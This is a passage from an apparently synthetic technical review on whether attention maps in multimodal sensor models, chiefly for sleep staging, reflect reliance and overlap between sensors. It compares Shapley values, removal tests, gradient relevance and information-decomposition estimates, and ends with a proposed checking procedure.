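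### Attention weights and Shapley values

Leave-one-out has its own flaw. If two inputs carry the same information and the model needs only one of them, deleting either changes nothing, so both score zero. The Shapley value, from game theory, avoids this by averaging the amount a player adds to a group's payoff over all the orders in which the players could join. Suppose each of two identical sensors raises accuracy by 20 points if it is added first and by nothing if it is added second. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 10 points.

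Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, asked whether attention weights could be the Shapley values of some game with tokens as players. Their proof that they cannot works by contradiction:

1. Shapley values always add up to the payoff of the full group. If attention weights are Shapley values, the payoff must be the total amount of attention, and each token's value must be the attention it receives.
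2. When a token leaves, the weights in the remaining rows adjust so that each row still adds up to 1. A token that attends to others therefore adds exactly 1 to the total, namely its own row, whichever tokens are already there. Its Shapley value is 1.
3. Every such token has the same value, so if one receives more attention than another, the weights can't be Shapley values.
4. A token that receives attention but gives none, such as an input to the first layer, has no row. It adds 0 to any group, which contradicts the positive attention it receives.

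The exception is a degenerate model in which every token receives the same total attention. Suppose an ECG token gives 0.3 of its attention to itself and 0.7 to an EEG token, which gives 0.2 to the ECG token and 0.8 to itself. The ECG token receives 0.5 in total and the EEG token receives 1.5. But each has a Shapley value of 1, because either token alone would give all its attention to itself, for a total of 1, and adding the other raises the total to 2.

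Ethayarajh and Jurafsky reach the opposite result for attention flow, the method that treats weights as pipe capacities. If the players are tokens from one layer and the payoff is the total flow, each token's outgoing flow is its Shapley value. They calculate the flow once, for the complete network, so removing a token takes away its own flow and leaves the others unchanged. A token therefore adds its own flow to any group it joins, and its Shapley value, the average of these contributions, equals that flow.

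The contrast depends on this choice, because if we also calculated the raw weights only once and didn't rescale them when a token left, the ECG would add 0.5 to every group and the EEG 1.5, and these totals would be Shapley values too. In both proofs, the payoff is an amount of attention, not the model's prediction. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that total flow doesn't reflect whether a prediction is correct. They recommend attention flow for its theoretical guarantees, but these only ensure that the flow is divided fairly. A sensor could have a large share of the flow without affecting the output.

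### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to someone who knows the subject, and faithful if it reflects what determined the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that much of the dispute comes from confusing the two. Adversarial weights are evidence against treating attention as the only faithful explanation of a prediction, but an explanation can be plausible whether or not others exist. Sleep researchers who note that their attention maps agree with physiology are giving evidence of plausibility.

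*CVTA* (Joshi and Hauskrecht, 2026) describes a forecasting model for intensive-care patients that shows the difference. For a patient with dangerously high lactate, the lactate forecast gave its largest weights to bicarbonate (0.22), lactate itself (0.17) and breathing rate (0.11). The paper attributes the weights on bicarbonate and breathing rate to the body's response to acid in the blood, which is sound physiology, and the weight on lactate to the signal's short-term continuity. But the model computes its queries from the identity of the variable it is forecasting, and its keys from whether and how long ago each variable was measured. The measured values affect only the value vectors. A patient with normal lactate and the same measurement times would have exactly the same weights, so the weights can't be a response to the high lactate.

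Joshi and Hauskrecht also tested faithfulness by applying Serrano and Smith's method to 37 physiological variables. Erasing the three most-attended variables raised the mean squared error by 0.0417, from about 0.002. Erasing the three least-attended ones changed it by about 0.00001. The first result is strong evidence that the variables with large weights matter in this model, which has one attention layer and no encoder to mix the variables beforehand. Part of the increase may come from giving the later layers combinations that were absent from training. The second result is partly a product of the method, since setting a weight to zero changes little when the weight is already almost zero. Joshi and Hauskrecht didn't compare attention with a gradient ranking or a random one, so the test can't show whether another ranking would have done better.

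In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) scored faithfulness and plausibility separately. Their models predict outcomes such as death or readmission from 48 hours of intensive-care data on more than 130 variables. To measure faithfulness, they replaced each method's highest-ranked measurements with the patient's nearest other value of the same variable and recorded how much the prediction changed. To measure plausibility, they checked whether the highest-ranked measurements were those that a standard scale of organ failure marks as severe; a plausibility score of 0.5 is chance. The table compares attention with a gradient method (TSR) and a method that removes features over time windows (WinIT), for the four models that had attention scores.

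| | Discrete | Discrete, pretrained | HyMaTE | STraTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness: attention | 0.053 | 0.019 | 0.051 | 0.016 |
| Faithfulness: TSR | 0.063 | 0.054 | 0.062 | 0.071 |
| Faithfulness: WinIT | 0.020 | 0.030 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| Faithfulness: random | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.007 |
| Plausibility: attention | 0.570 | 0.539 | 0.554 | 0.551 |
| Plausibility: TSR | 0.566 | 0.573 | 0.625 | 0.595 |
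| Plausibility: WinIT | 0.578 | 0.611 | 0.611 | 0.621 |

In all four models, attention is more faithful than a random ranking but less faithful than TSR. In HyMaTE, WinIT rates as more sensible than attention on a clinician's scale but is less faithful to the model. These results are averages over several tasks, and the order can change. When the first model predicted deaths in one of the two databases, attention scored 0.100 and TSR scored 0.088. On newer patients from the other database, attention scored 0.097 and TSR scored 0.046.

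### What carries over to sensors

The effect of the encoder carries over best to cross-modal maps. Jain and Wallace found it, as did Serrano and Smith using different tests, and it has a clear mechanism, since the encoder mixes tokens before the attention layer. In a text model, those tokens are the words that the researcher wants to rank. A table of modalities becomes harder to interpret only when the network mixes information between sensors. If each sensor has its own encoder, as in the sleep system of *NAPS*, mixing one second of EEG with the next leaves the EEG's total share as meaningful as before. The poor results for recurrent encoders therefore apply mainly to networks like TransFuser that exchange information between sensors at several stages.

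Adversarial weights should be harder to find with only a few sensors. Suppose a model has a linear classifier and one token for each of four sensors, so that only three of the attention weights can vary independently. With a yes-or-no output, the weights can still change in two independent ways without affecting the prediction. With five sleep stages, they generally can't change at all without affecting it, because the five probabilities fix four quantities. The weights have more freedom if two sensors have nearly the same value vectors, as identical sensors would, if each sensor has many tokens, or if the later layers can adapt during training. Among the sensor studies, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi and colleagues came closest to an adversarial test when they used a setting that exaggerated the differences between attention scores. This changed the weights considerably but barely changed the AUC.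 No one seems to have trained a sensor model to keep its predictions while changing its averaged attention map as much as possible.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's uniform baseline can be applied to cross-modal attention unchanged. *NAPS* in effect already includes this test for its sleep system, and on several datasets a plain average of the streams did almost as well as learned weights. By Wiegreffe and Pinter's standard, the learned weights on those datasets are a poor source of explanations.

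The correlation tests are harder to transfer. Four sensors give only six pairs to compare, so τ can take just seven values and a single recording provides little evidence. Overlap also makes leave-one-out a less reliable measure of importance, since two sensors that can replace each other may both score close to zero. Importance measures are in doubt even for text models. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) cites work by Neely and colleagues that found little correlation among a range of them, which makes disagreement with any one measure weaker evidence against attention. Deleting a word leaves a shorter text, but a continuous signal needs a replacement, such as a flat line or another moment from the same patient, and the measured effect depends on the researcher's choice.

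The 2019 papers also dealt mostly with classifiers that have a single attention layer. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) partly notes this when it describes them as studies of encoder models. Recent experiments on transformers have given similar results. *Contribution Weights* (2026) finds that, in language models, a measure that accounts for the value vectors identifies critical tokens better than attention does. In *Warranted Attention*, Yu and Ha (2026) start from the premise that attended items may not be useful, and train a gate that controls how much of each one is passed on. On a task of finding passages that support an answer, the gate let through 89% of the contribution from supporting passages and about half of that from distracting ones. The ranking of passages improved only slightly, from 0.911 to 0.914 on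 a scale with a maximum of 1.

*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) gives an example closer to reading a sensor table. It describes a network trained on a number theory problem, where each input corresponds to a whole number. Attention correctly indicated that the prime numbers matter most. But the input with the largest causal effect, 31, received almost no attention, while 11, one of the two most-attended primes, was not among the ten most influential inputs. A sensor map could similarly show correctly that the head sensors matter more than the chest sensor, but be wrong about which head sensor matters most.

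The largest difference is that cross-modal maps are averaged over recordings, and the text studies offer little guidance on this. Wiegreffe and Pinter measured how far attention moved within each text. If an adversary moved 0.05 of the attention weight from EEG to EOG in every recording, the distance within each recording would be small, but the averaged map would show the full 0.05 shift. If it moved large amounts in opposite directions in different recordings, the averaged map might not change. A large distance between two models' attention weights on single inputs therefore doesn't tell us how much their averaged maps differ.

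Average attention can also fail to distinguish success from failure. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied language models told not to use a certain word. In the cases where the models were most likely to use the word, attention to it averaged 0.011 when they used it and 0.012 when they avoided it, and attention to the words "Do not" averaged 0.006 either way.

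## How can reliance and overlap be measured more directly?

Reliance is defined by what happens when a sensor's information is missing, so the most direct way to measure it is to remove that information. Overlap is a property of the signals, and researchers can measure it by comparing how well different sets of sensors perform or by estimating the shared information from the recordings. All of these methods can mislead, and some give different results for the same model.

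### Replacing a sensor's signal

In a removal test, researchers run a trained model on a set of recordings, run it again with one sensor's signal replaced, and measure the change in accuracy or predicted probabilities. A network built for four signals still needs four inputs, so the result depends on what replaces the removed signal.

| Replacement | Advantage | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
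| Zeros or the training average | Simple and repeatable | A flat signal may be unlike anything in training, or may count as evidence |
| Noise | Can imitate a real fault | The result depends on the type and strength of the noise |
| The same sensor from another recording | The signal itself is realistic | The sensors now contradict one another |
| Deleting the sensor's tokens | Needs no artificial signal | The other attention weights rise to fill each row |

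Muscle tone falls during REM sleep, so a flat EMG trace looks like evidence of REM. If a model labels more windows as REM after a flat trace replaces the real EMG, the flat trace itself may have caused the change, rather than the loss of the real signal.

Shuffling a sensor's signals between recordings avoids flat signals, but it can create combinations that never occur in a sleeper, and conflicting evidence can hurt a model more than missing evidence. A less disruptive version swaps signals only between windows of the same sleep stage. The swapped signal still matches the stage but no longer matches the other sensors moment by moment. If accuracy falls, the model was probably using relations between the signals.

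Training can include the values that replace a missing modality. Kenneth, Khosmood and Edalat (2026), in *Mitigating Strong-Modality Collapse in Multimodal Learning via Inverted Asymmetric Fusion*, trained models to recognize humour from text, sound and video. After 15 passes through the training data, only 40% of examples kept all three modalities. Each pair of modalities appeared without the third in 10% of examples, and each modality appeared alone in 10%, with zeros replacing whatever was missing. Such a model has been trained on zeros, but it has also learned to work with missing modalities, so it may rely less on each one than an ordinarily trained model would.

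Kenneth and colleagues also tested one modality at a time inside a trained model, by sending its internal representation directly to a classifier. In a model where all the modalities attended to one another, text alone scored 56.4%, compared with 74.9% for a separate text-only model. They conclude that fusion had damaged text, the strongest modality. However, a representation can also score badly alone because training has adapted it to work with the others. They explain the weaker modalities' lower scores this way. A low score therefore doesn't show that the full model makes little use of a sensor.

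### Removal tests in sleep staging

Ellis, Sendi and colleagues (2023), in *Novel methods for elucidating modality importance in multimodal electrophysiology classifiers*, compared two ways of replacing a channel's signal in a network that stages sleep from one channel each of EEG, EOG and EMG. The network is convolutional and has no attention, but the same tests would work on a transformer. The data came from 22 people with insomnia, each recorded on two nights, one after taking a sleeping drug and one after a placebo, which gave 42,218 windows of 30 seconds. They trained the network ten times, each time with 17 people for training, two for validation and three for testing. The average F1 score, out of 100, ranged from 39.9 for the lightest stage of sleep (NREM1) to 73.3 for the next stage (NREM2).

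The first replacement was zeros. The second imitated mains interference by combining a 50 Hz wave of amplitude 0.1 with random noise that had a standard deviation of 0.1. The real signals had a standard deviation of 1. Electrodes often pick up mains hum, and a faulty one may record nothing else, so Ellis and colleagues reasoned that a network should learn to ignore it. For each sleep stage, they measured the percentage change in the number of windows that the network labelled correctly. For example, a drop from 100 correctly labelled REM windows to 60 was a change of −40%.

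Both replacements gave the same overall result. EEG was the most important sensor for recognizing wakefulness, NREM2, deep sleep and REM sleep, while EOG was the most important for NREM1. EMG mattered little for any stage.

The imitation hum had a significantly larger effect than zeros in several cases, which Ellis and colleagues take as support for replacements designed for the type of signal. But a larger effect isn't necessarily a more accurate one, because noise can push predictions towards a particular stage. The hum may also have been weaker than intended. These recordings have 100 samples per second, exactly two for each cycle of a 50 Hz wave. Depending on where in the cycle the samples fall, they either alternate between positive and negative values or are all zero, which leaves only random noise in the replacement.

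They also measured how much the probability of the network's original answer changed for each window. This can detect reliance even if the answer stays the same or was wrong to begin with. In one person's recording, EOG mattered more than EEG for recognizing wakefulness during the first 20 minutes, the reverse of the overall result. Averaging over recordings can therefore hide differences in a removal test, as it can in an attention map.

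Ellis and colleagues note that they adapted an architecture designed for EEG, which may extract less from the other two signals. The ranking applies to this network, and another network might use the same EOG signal more.

### Training again without the sensor

Removing a sensor from a trained model measures how much that model uses it. Training a new model without the sensor measures how well the remaining sensors can replace it. For an example of the second test, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal-aware reliability assessment of single-channel EEG for transformer-based sleep staging*, trained separate models on single EEG channels and on the same channels combined with an electrode beside the left or right eye. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

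| EEG position | EEG alone | With left EOG | With right EOG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front left (F3) | 75.3 | 80.0 | 78.3 |
| Front right (F4) | 73.0 | 77.7 | 77.4 |
| Centre left (C3) | 77.2 | 80.3 | 79.4 |
| Centre right (C4) | 76.8 | 81.5 | 78.6 |
| Back left (O1) | 72.3 | 77.9 | 76.0 |
| Back right (O2) | 70.8 | 78.6 | 71.8 |

The benefit of adding EOG ranges from 1 to 8 points, and both extremes occur with the same EEG channel. It also depends on the sleep stage. Adding the left EOG to F3 raised the F1 score from 34.5 to 73.6 for REM sleep, but only from 86.5 to 88.7 for deep sleep. The data came from only ten people, so small differences in the table are unreliable. The two-sensor models also have an extra fusion module, which could account for part of the gain.

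Adding the left EOG to C4 improved the result by 4.7 points, which suggests that this EEG channel can't fully replace EOG. Like the comparison of TransFuser trained with and without LiDAR, this difference doesn't show how much the two-sensor model's performance would drop if one of its sensors failed.

### Why sensors have to be removed together

Removing one sensor at a time can miss the importance of both when either can substitute for the other. Suppose a model has an AUC of 0.90 with sensors A and B, 0.88 with either one alone, and 0.50 (chance) with neither. Removing either one lowers the AUC by only 0.02, so each looks almost useless, but removing both lowers it by 0.40.

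Write v(A) for the performance with A alone, v(AB) for the performance with both, and v(none) for the performance with neither. An overlap term can then be defined as

v(A) + v(B) − v(AB) − v(none).

Here the overlap is 0.88 + 0.88 − 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.36. Each sensor's Shapley value is 0.20, the average of its contribution when added first (0.38) and when added second (0.02).

| | Neither | A alone | B alone | Both | Loss from removing one | Overlap term | Shapley value of each |
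|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly interchangeable | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Separate contributions | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Exclusive-or target | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.25 |

The first two cases have the same Shapley values, so those values can't be used to determine whether the sensors overlap. For the exclusive-or target, the term is negative because the gain from using the sensors together is larger than the sum of their separate gains.

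Experiments suggest that removing one modality at a time does not detect redundancy. In *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions*, Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) estimated the redundant, unique and synergistic information in trained models' predictions, then measured how much performance dropped when a modality was missing. The drop correlated with the modality's unique information at 0.8. Among cases with almost no unique information, it correlated with synergy at 0.73 and with redundancy at only 0.01.

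The balanced accuracies that Fang and colleagues reported for sleep staging give a rough lower bound on the overlap between EEG and EOG. If the two together do no better than all four sensors, their overlap term is at least 0.717 (EEG alone) + 0.697 (EOG alone) − 0.737 (all four sensors) − 0.2 (guessing) = 0.477. Each value comes from a separately trained model, so the result describes how far the two sensors can replace each other, not how much the four-sensor model relies on either.

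The overlap term measures overlap in performance, not in bits, and its size depends on the performance measure. Suppose two sensors respond to the same outcome with independent Gaussian noise, and each has an AUC of 0.88. Their best combination has an AUC of about 0.95, so the term is 0.31, not far below the 0.36 for the nearly interchangeable pair. A large term therefore doesn't show that one signal nearly duplicates the other. It is large partly because AUC can't exceed 1, which limits how much the second sensor can add.

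With more than two sensors, researchers also have to decide whether to keep the others in place when measuring the overlap between two. If A, B and C are identical, removing any two of them changes nothing as long as the third remains. The overlap term for A and B is then 0.88 + 0.88 − 0.88 − 0.88 = 0 when C is present throughout, even though A and B are identical. Testing every combination avoids this problem, but the number of combinations rises from 16 for four sensors to more than a million for 20 channels.

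### Shapley scores for modalities

Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, use Shapley values to measure how much models for images and text use each modality. Their players are tokens. They mask different subsets, replacing words with a mask token and image patches with zeros, and record the model's output each time. Averaging the changes gives each token j a value φ_j, and the text's share is

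Σ_text |φ_j| / (Σ_text |φ_j| + Σ_image |φ_j|).

Forty tokens have about a trillion subsets, so they sample 2p + 1 subsets for p tokens, or 81 for 40.

The method measures reliance from the model's output because accuracy can miss it. Suppose a model correctly judges that a picture of a dog doesn't match a caption about a cat. If a researcher deletes the picture, the model will probably still answer that they don't match, so accuracy stays the same even though the model may have used the picture the first time. The method also works when the model is wrong. In a test on photographs, one model wrongly accepted every mismatched pair, and the method still attributed 62.8% of the contribution on those pairs to text.

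Different methods give different results for LXMERT, a model that answers questions about images. Its accuracy is 72.5% with both inputs, 31% without the image and 8% without the question, so deleting inputs makes the text look much more important than the image. Parcalabescu and Frank compare this with an earlier score based on exchanging inputs between examples, which was 41.6 for text and 32.5 for images. Their own method gives text 51.5% of the contribution, which they describe as balanced. They argue that the deletion result reflects the task more than the model, because without a question it isn't clear whether the answer should be a number or a colour.

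A model's reliance on each modality also depends on its inputs. When LXMERT judged whether photographs matched their captions, text contributed 35.5% for matching pairs and 62.8% for mismatched ones, so one figure can't describe its reliance on text in general.

Taking absolute values of noisy estimates inflates a sensor's total, and the inflation grows with its number of tokens. If a useless token's estimated value has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.01, its average absolute value is about 0.008. Thirty such tokens add about 0.24 to a sensor's total, while five add about 0.04. Averaging over recordings doesn't remove this bias, because positive and negative errors can no longer cancel. Parcalabescu and Frank found that the number of sampled subsets made little difference to averages over a dataset, but they also kept the numbers of text and image tokens similar. With only a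 few sensors, it is simpler to treat each whole sensor as one player and test every combination, which requires no sampling or absolute values.

### Gradients and relevance

Masking takes many runs of the model. A cheaper approach keeps the attention weights but multiplies each one by its estimated effect on the output. In *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) compute

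Ā = average over heads of (∇A ⊙ A)⁺,

where A is a head's table of attention weights, ∇A is the gradient of the chosen output with respect to those weights, ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and ⁺ sets negative results to zero. If an ECG token has a weight of 0.8 and a gradient of 0.05, while an EEG token has a weight of 0.2 and a gradient of 1, their scores are 0.04 and 0.20. The gradient depends on the value vector and on how the later layers use it, so a large weight on a tiny value vector no longer gives a high score.

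Chefer and colleagues trace the scores back to the input with a relevance table R, which starts as the identity matrix. In joint self-attention, each layer updates R to R + ĀR. This resembles attention rollout, but the gradients make the result specific to one output, such as REM sleep. For cross-attention, they keep separate tables for relevance within and between modalities. The tables between modalities start at zero, and each update accounts for how much the tokens on both sides have already mixed.

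The method was tested by removing tokens in order of relevance and calculating the area under the accuracy curve. LXMERT's accuracy held up well even with more than 80% of the image tokens removed, least relevant first, and the method clearly outperformed the alternatives. Its advantage over rollout was smaller in a model that only classifies images.

| Order of removal | Raw attention | Rollout | Gradient-weighted attention |
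|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first (lower is better) | 23.99 | 20.05 | 17.32 |
| Least relevant first (higher is better) | 45.55 | 53.10 | 54.61 |

The tests on LXMERT rank tokens within one modality while the other stays complete. They support using the method to find which parts of a signal matter, but don't show that summing the scores would rank whole sensors correctly.

Gradients can also miss a model's reliance on sensors that overlap. Suppose the output is a + b − ab, where a and b are the evidence from two sensors and each can be 0 or 1. If both are 1, the output is 1 and both gradients are zero, because either sensor is sufficient without the other. Removing both sensors would still lower the output to 0. Conversely, a sensor whose value vector is constant can score highly without supplying any information about the recording.

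Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with a relevance of 1 at the chosen output and divides it backwards through the network. In its simplest form, if EEG contributes 3 and EOG contributes 1 to a unit's input, they receive 75% and 25% of that unit's relevance. The method doesn't replace any signals, so it avoids unrealistic inputs. But relevance can be divided by different rules, and Ellis and colleagues found that the choice of rule affected how the signals ranked. Of the three versions they tried, two matched the removal tests in ranking EOG as most important for NREM1. Only one matched the removal tests' order for REM sleep, with EEG first, then EOG and EMG.

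Fang and colleagues used relative source variance, which involves changing the inputs but measures the effect on units inside the network. A sensor could affect those units a great deal without affecting the prediction.

### Estimating shared information in bits

Partial information decomposition can be applied directly to the recordings, without first training a model and explaining it. Liang and colleagues use an earlier definition that compares the real data with hypothetical datasets, which keep each sensor's relation to the target but may change the relation between the two sensors. Synergy is the information that the two sensors together provide about the target in the real data, minus the least they provide in any of the hypothetical datasets.

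In the exclusive-or example, each sensor alone is unrelated to the target, so one allowed dataset has the two sensors together providing no information about the target. The smallest amount is therefore 0 bits. The real pair provides 1 bit, so synergy is 1 bit. When the target is a copy of two independent bits, only the real dataset is allowed, and the definition gives zero redundancy, as the identity property requires.

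Liang and colleagues developed two estimators. CVX sorts the signals into a limited number of bins or clusters and computes its estimate by convex optimization. BATCH handles continuous signals with many dimensions by training a neural network on small batches. Both recovered the exact values for simple functions of two bits but did less well on artificial data with many dimensions.

| Artificial data | Method | Redundancy | Unique 1 | Unique 2 | Synergy |
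|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only redundancy | Truth | 0.58 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | CVX | 0.16 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| | BATCH | 0.29 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Only synergy | Truth | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.56 |
| | CVX | 0.07 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| | BATCH | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.15 |

Both methods identified the main type of information but found at most half of it. In the second dataset, they also labelled about a third of what they found as redundancy, although it contained none. Such estimates can help rank pairs of sensors, but the number of bits isn't reliable.

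Redundancy also depends on how researchers define the channels. When Liang and colleagues described the same points by distance and angle instead of horizontal and vertical position, the total information stayed the same but the redundancy disappeared. Sleep researchers face a similar choice between analysing the signals from two eye electrodes separately and using their sum and difference.

More recent estimators address some of these problems. *Partial Information Decomposition via Normalizing Flows in Latent Gaussian Distributions* (2025) transforms signals to be approximately Gaussian, which makes the optimization faster and more accurate. Its estimates are biased if the transformed signals are far from Gaussian, and the error may grow with fewer samples. *Efficient Quantification of Multimodal Interaction at Sample Level* (2025) proposes estimates for individual samples, which could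 show whether two sensors overlap only at certain moments.

Some datasets don't contain enough information to determine synergy. For example, a sleep laboratory might have labelled recordings from single sensors but only unlabelled recordings from several sensors together. The survey *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026) cites a proof that synergy generally can't be recovered from such data, although researchers can calculate upper and lower bounds. Researchers also haven't agreed on how to define the quantities they want to estimate. Liardi, Down and colleagues count at least 19 approaches in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (2026).

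In the benchmark *When Does Text Inform?*, Andrews and Mengaldo (2026) tested six estimators on data where they controlled what was informative. They paired an artificial signal with text that described its future correctly, incorrectly or not at all. All six rated the correct text as most informative. But the decomposition method and a nearest-neighbour method gave almost the same value to incorrect and irrelevant text, even though the incorrect text was informative. 70% of it was the opposite of the truth, so a model could learn to reverse it.

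The true quantity cannot be negative, but the nearest-neighbour estimates became negative as the number of dimensions approached √(N/2), where N is the number of samples. This limit is about 25 dimensions for the benchmark's 1,279 samples. By the same formula, a token of 512 numbers, like those in the sleep model of Fang and colleagues, would need more than 500,000 samples.

Subtracting one estimate from another can also produce negative values. Suppose one sensor provides 1.00 bit about the target and both together provide 1.05 bits, so the second adds 0.05. If the estimates are 1.02 and 0.97, the second sensor appears to add −0.05. Errors that are small compared with the totals can be larger than the information the second sensor adds, especially when the sensors overlap heavily.

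### Predicting one sensor from another

Researchers can estimate how much information two sensors share by training a model to predict one signal from the other and testing it on new people. If the signal being predicted is Gaussian and the model explains a fraction R² of its variance, the sensors share at least −½ log₂(1 − R²) bits per sample, so an R² of 0.75 implies at least 1 bit. A poor prediction is only weak evidence that the sensors share little information, because a better model might predict more accurately from the same data. Even an accurate prediction may depend on something irrelevant to the task, such as mains hum in both signals.

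*Generalizable framework of eating episode detection on free-living wrist-worn wearable data* (Wang, De Schuyteneer and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to save battery power. The system recognizes eating from a wrist accelerometer and a gyroscope, which measures rotation. When the gyroscope is off, a network generates substitute gyroscope features from the acceleration. The table shows Cohen's kappa (agreement with the correct labels beyond chance) for 34 people.

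| Network | Acceleration only | Acceleration and generated features | Acceleration and real gyroscope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.608 | Not tested | 0.673 |
| Network with separate branches | Not tested | 0.670 | 0.713 |

The generated features are calculated entirely from acceleration, so they can't add information about eating that the acceleration lacks. The increase from 0.608 to 0.670 must therefore come from the different architecture or from what the network learned from gyroscope data during training. Comparing 0.670 with 0.713 is fairer because both results use the same architecture. This difference suggests that the real gyroscope still provides something that the network can't extract from acceleration.

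These results don't measure how well acceleration predicts rotation. Wang and colleagues trained the generator both to match the real gyroscope features and to help classify eating, so the features it generates can be useful without being accurate copies. To measure overlap, researchers would need the generator's prediction error for new people. They could compare it with the error when each acceleration signal is paired with rotation from another moment of the same activity. If the two errors were equal, the generator would have learned only what rotation is typical of that activity.

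### A procedure for checking an attention map

Kibria and colleagues reviewed multimodal attention models and found that researchers mostly evaluate explanations unsystematically. The following procedure draws on tests from different studies, but its thresholds and combinations of tests are untested.

1. **Compare the map with uniform attention and chance.** Calculate each cell's value under uniform attention, and draw the same map for several untrained copies of the network. Then apply Wiegreffe and Pinter's test by training the network with uniform attention weights. If accuracy hardly changes, there is little reason to interpret the learned ones.

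2. **Train the model with several random seeds.** Five runs would be a reasonable start. If the models are equally accurate but a cell is bright in some and dark in others, that cell can't be a measure of overlap, because the signals were the same each time.

3. **Mismatch the recordings.** Combine one person's EEG with another person's EOG from the same sleep stage, and compute the map again without retraining. Any part of a cell that survives can't depend on the moment-by-moment match between the two signals. It may reflect the sleep stage, the modality vectors or the number of tokens.

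4. **Plant sensors with known properties.** Add a copy of a real sensor, several noisier copies, and a sensor that carries no information about the person, such as the same signal from a random stranger. Give each the same number of tokens and its own modality vector, then retrain. For independent Gaussian samples with a variance of 1, copies with noise variances of 0.1, 1 and 10 share 1.73, 0.50 and 0.07 bits with the original. A map that measures overlap should put them in that order and put the stranger's signal last. Simulated data can add a pair that is informative only in combination, as in the synthetic datasets of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi and colleagues. If that pair is as bright as the copies, the map can't distinguish overlap from synergy.

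5. **Remove the sensors in every combination.** Use at least two kinds of replacement, and calculate the Shapley values and overlap terms. Compare the Shapley values with the attention shares, and the overlap terms with the cells between sensors. To find out whether the sensors can replace one another, repeat the comparison with models trained separately on each combination.

With four sensors and two kinds of replacement, the last step takes 31 evaluations per seed, one with every sensor intact and 30 with replacements, so five seeds need 155. Training a separate model for each of the 15 possible sensor combinations takes 75 training runs across five seeds. The comparison has little statistical power because four sensors form only six pairs. The correlation between two random rankings of six items has a standard deviation of 0.45, so a correlation of 0.6 in a single run could easily be chance.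 Agreement has to recur across seeds and, ideally, across datasets. Uncertainty estimates should also come from resampling people rather than windows, since neighbouring windows from one night are too similar to count as independent evidence.
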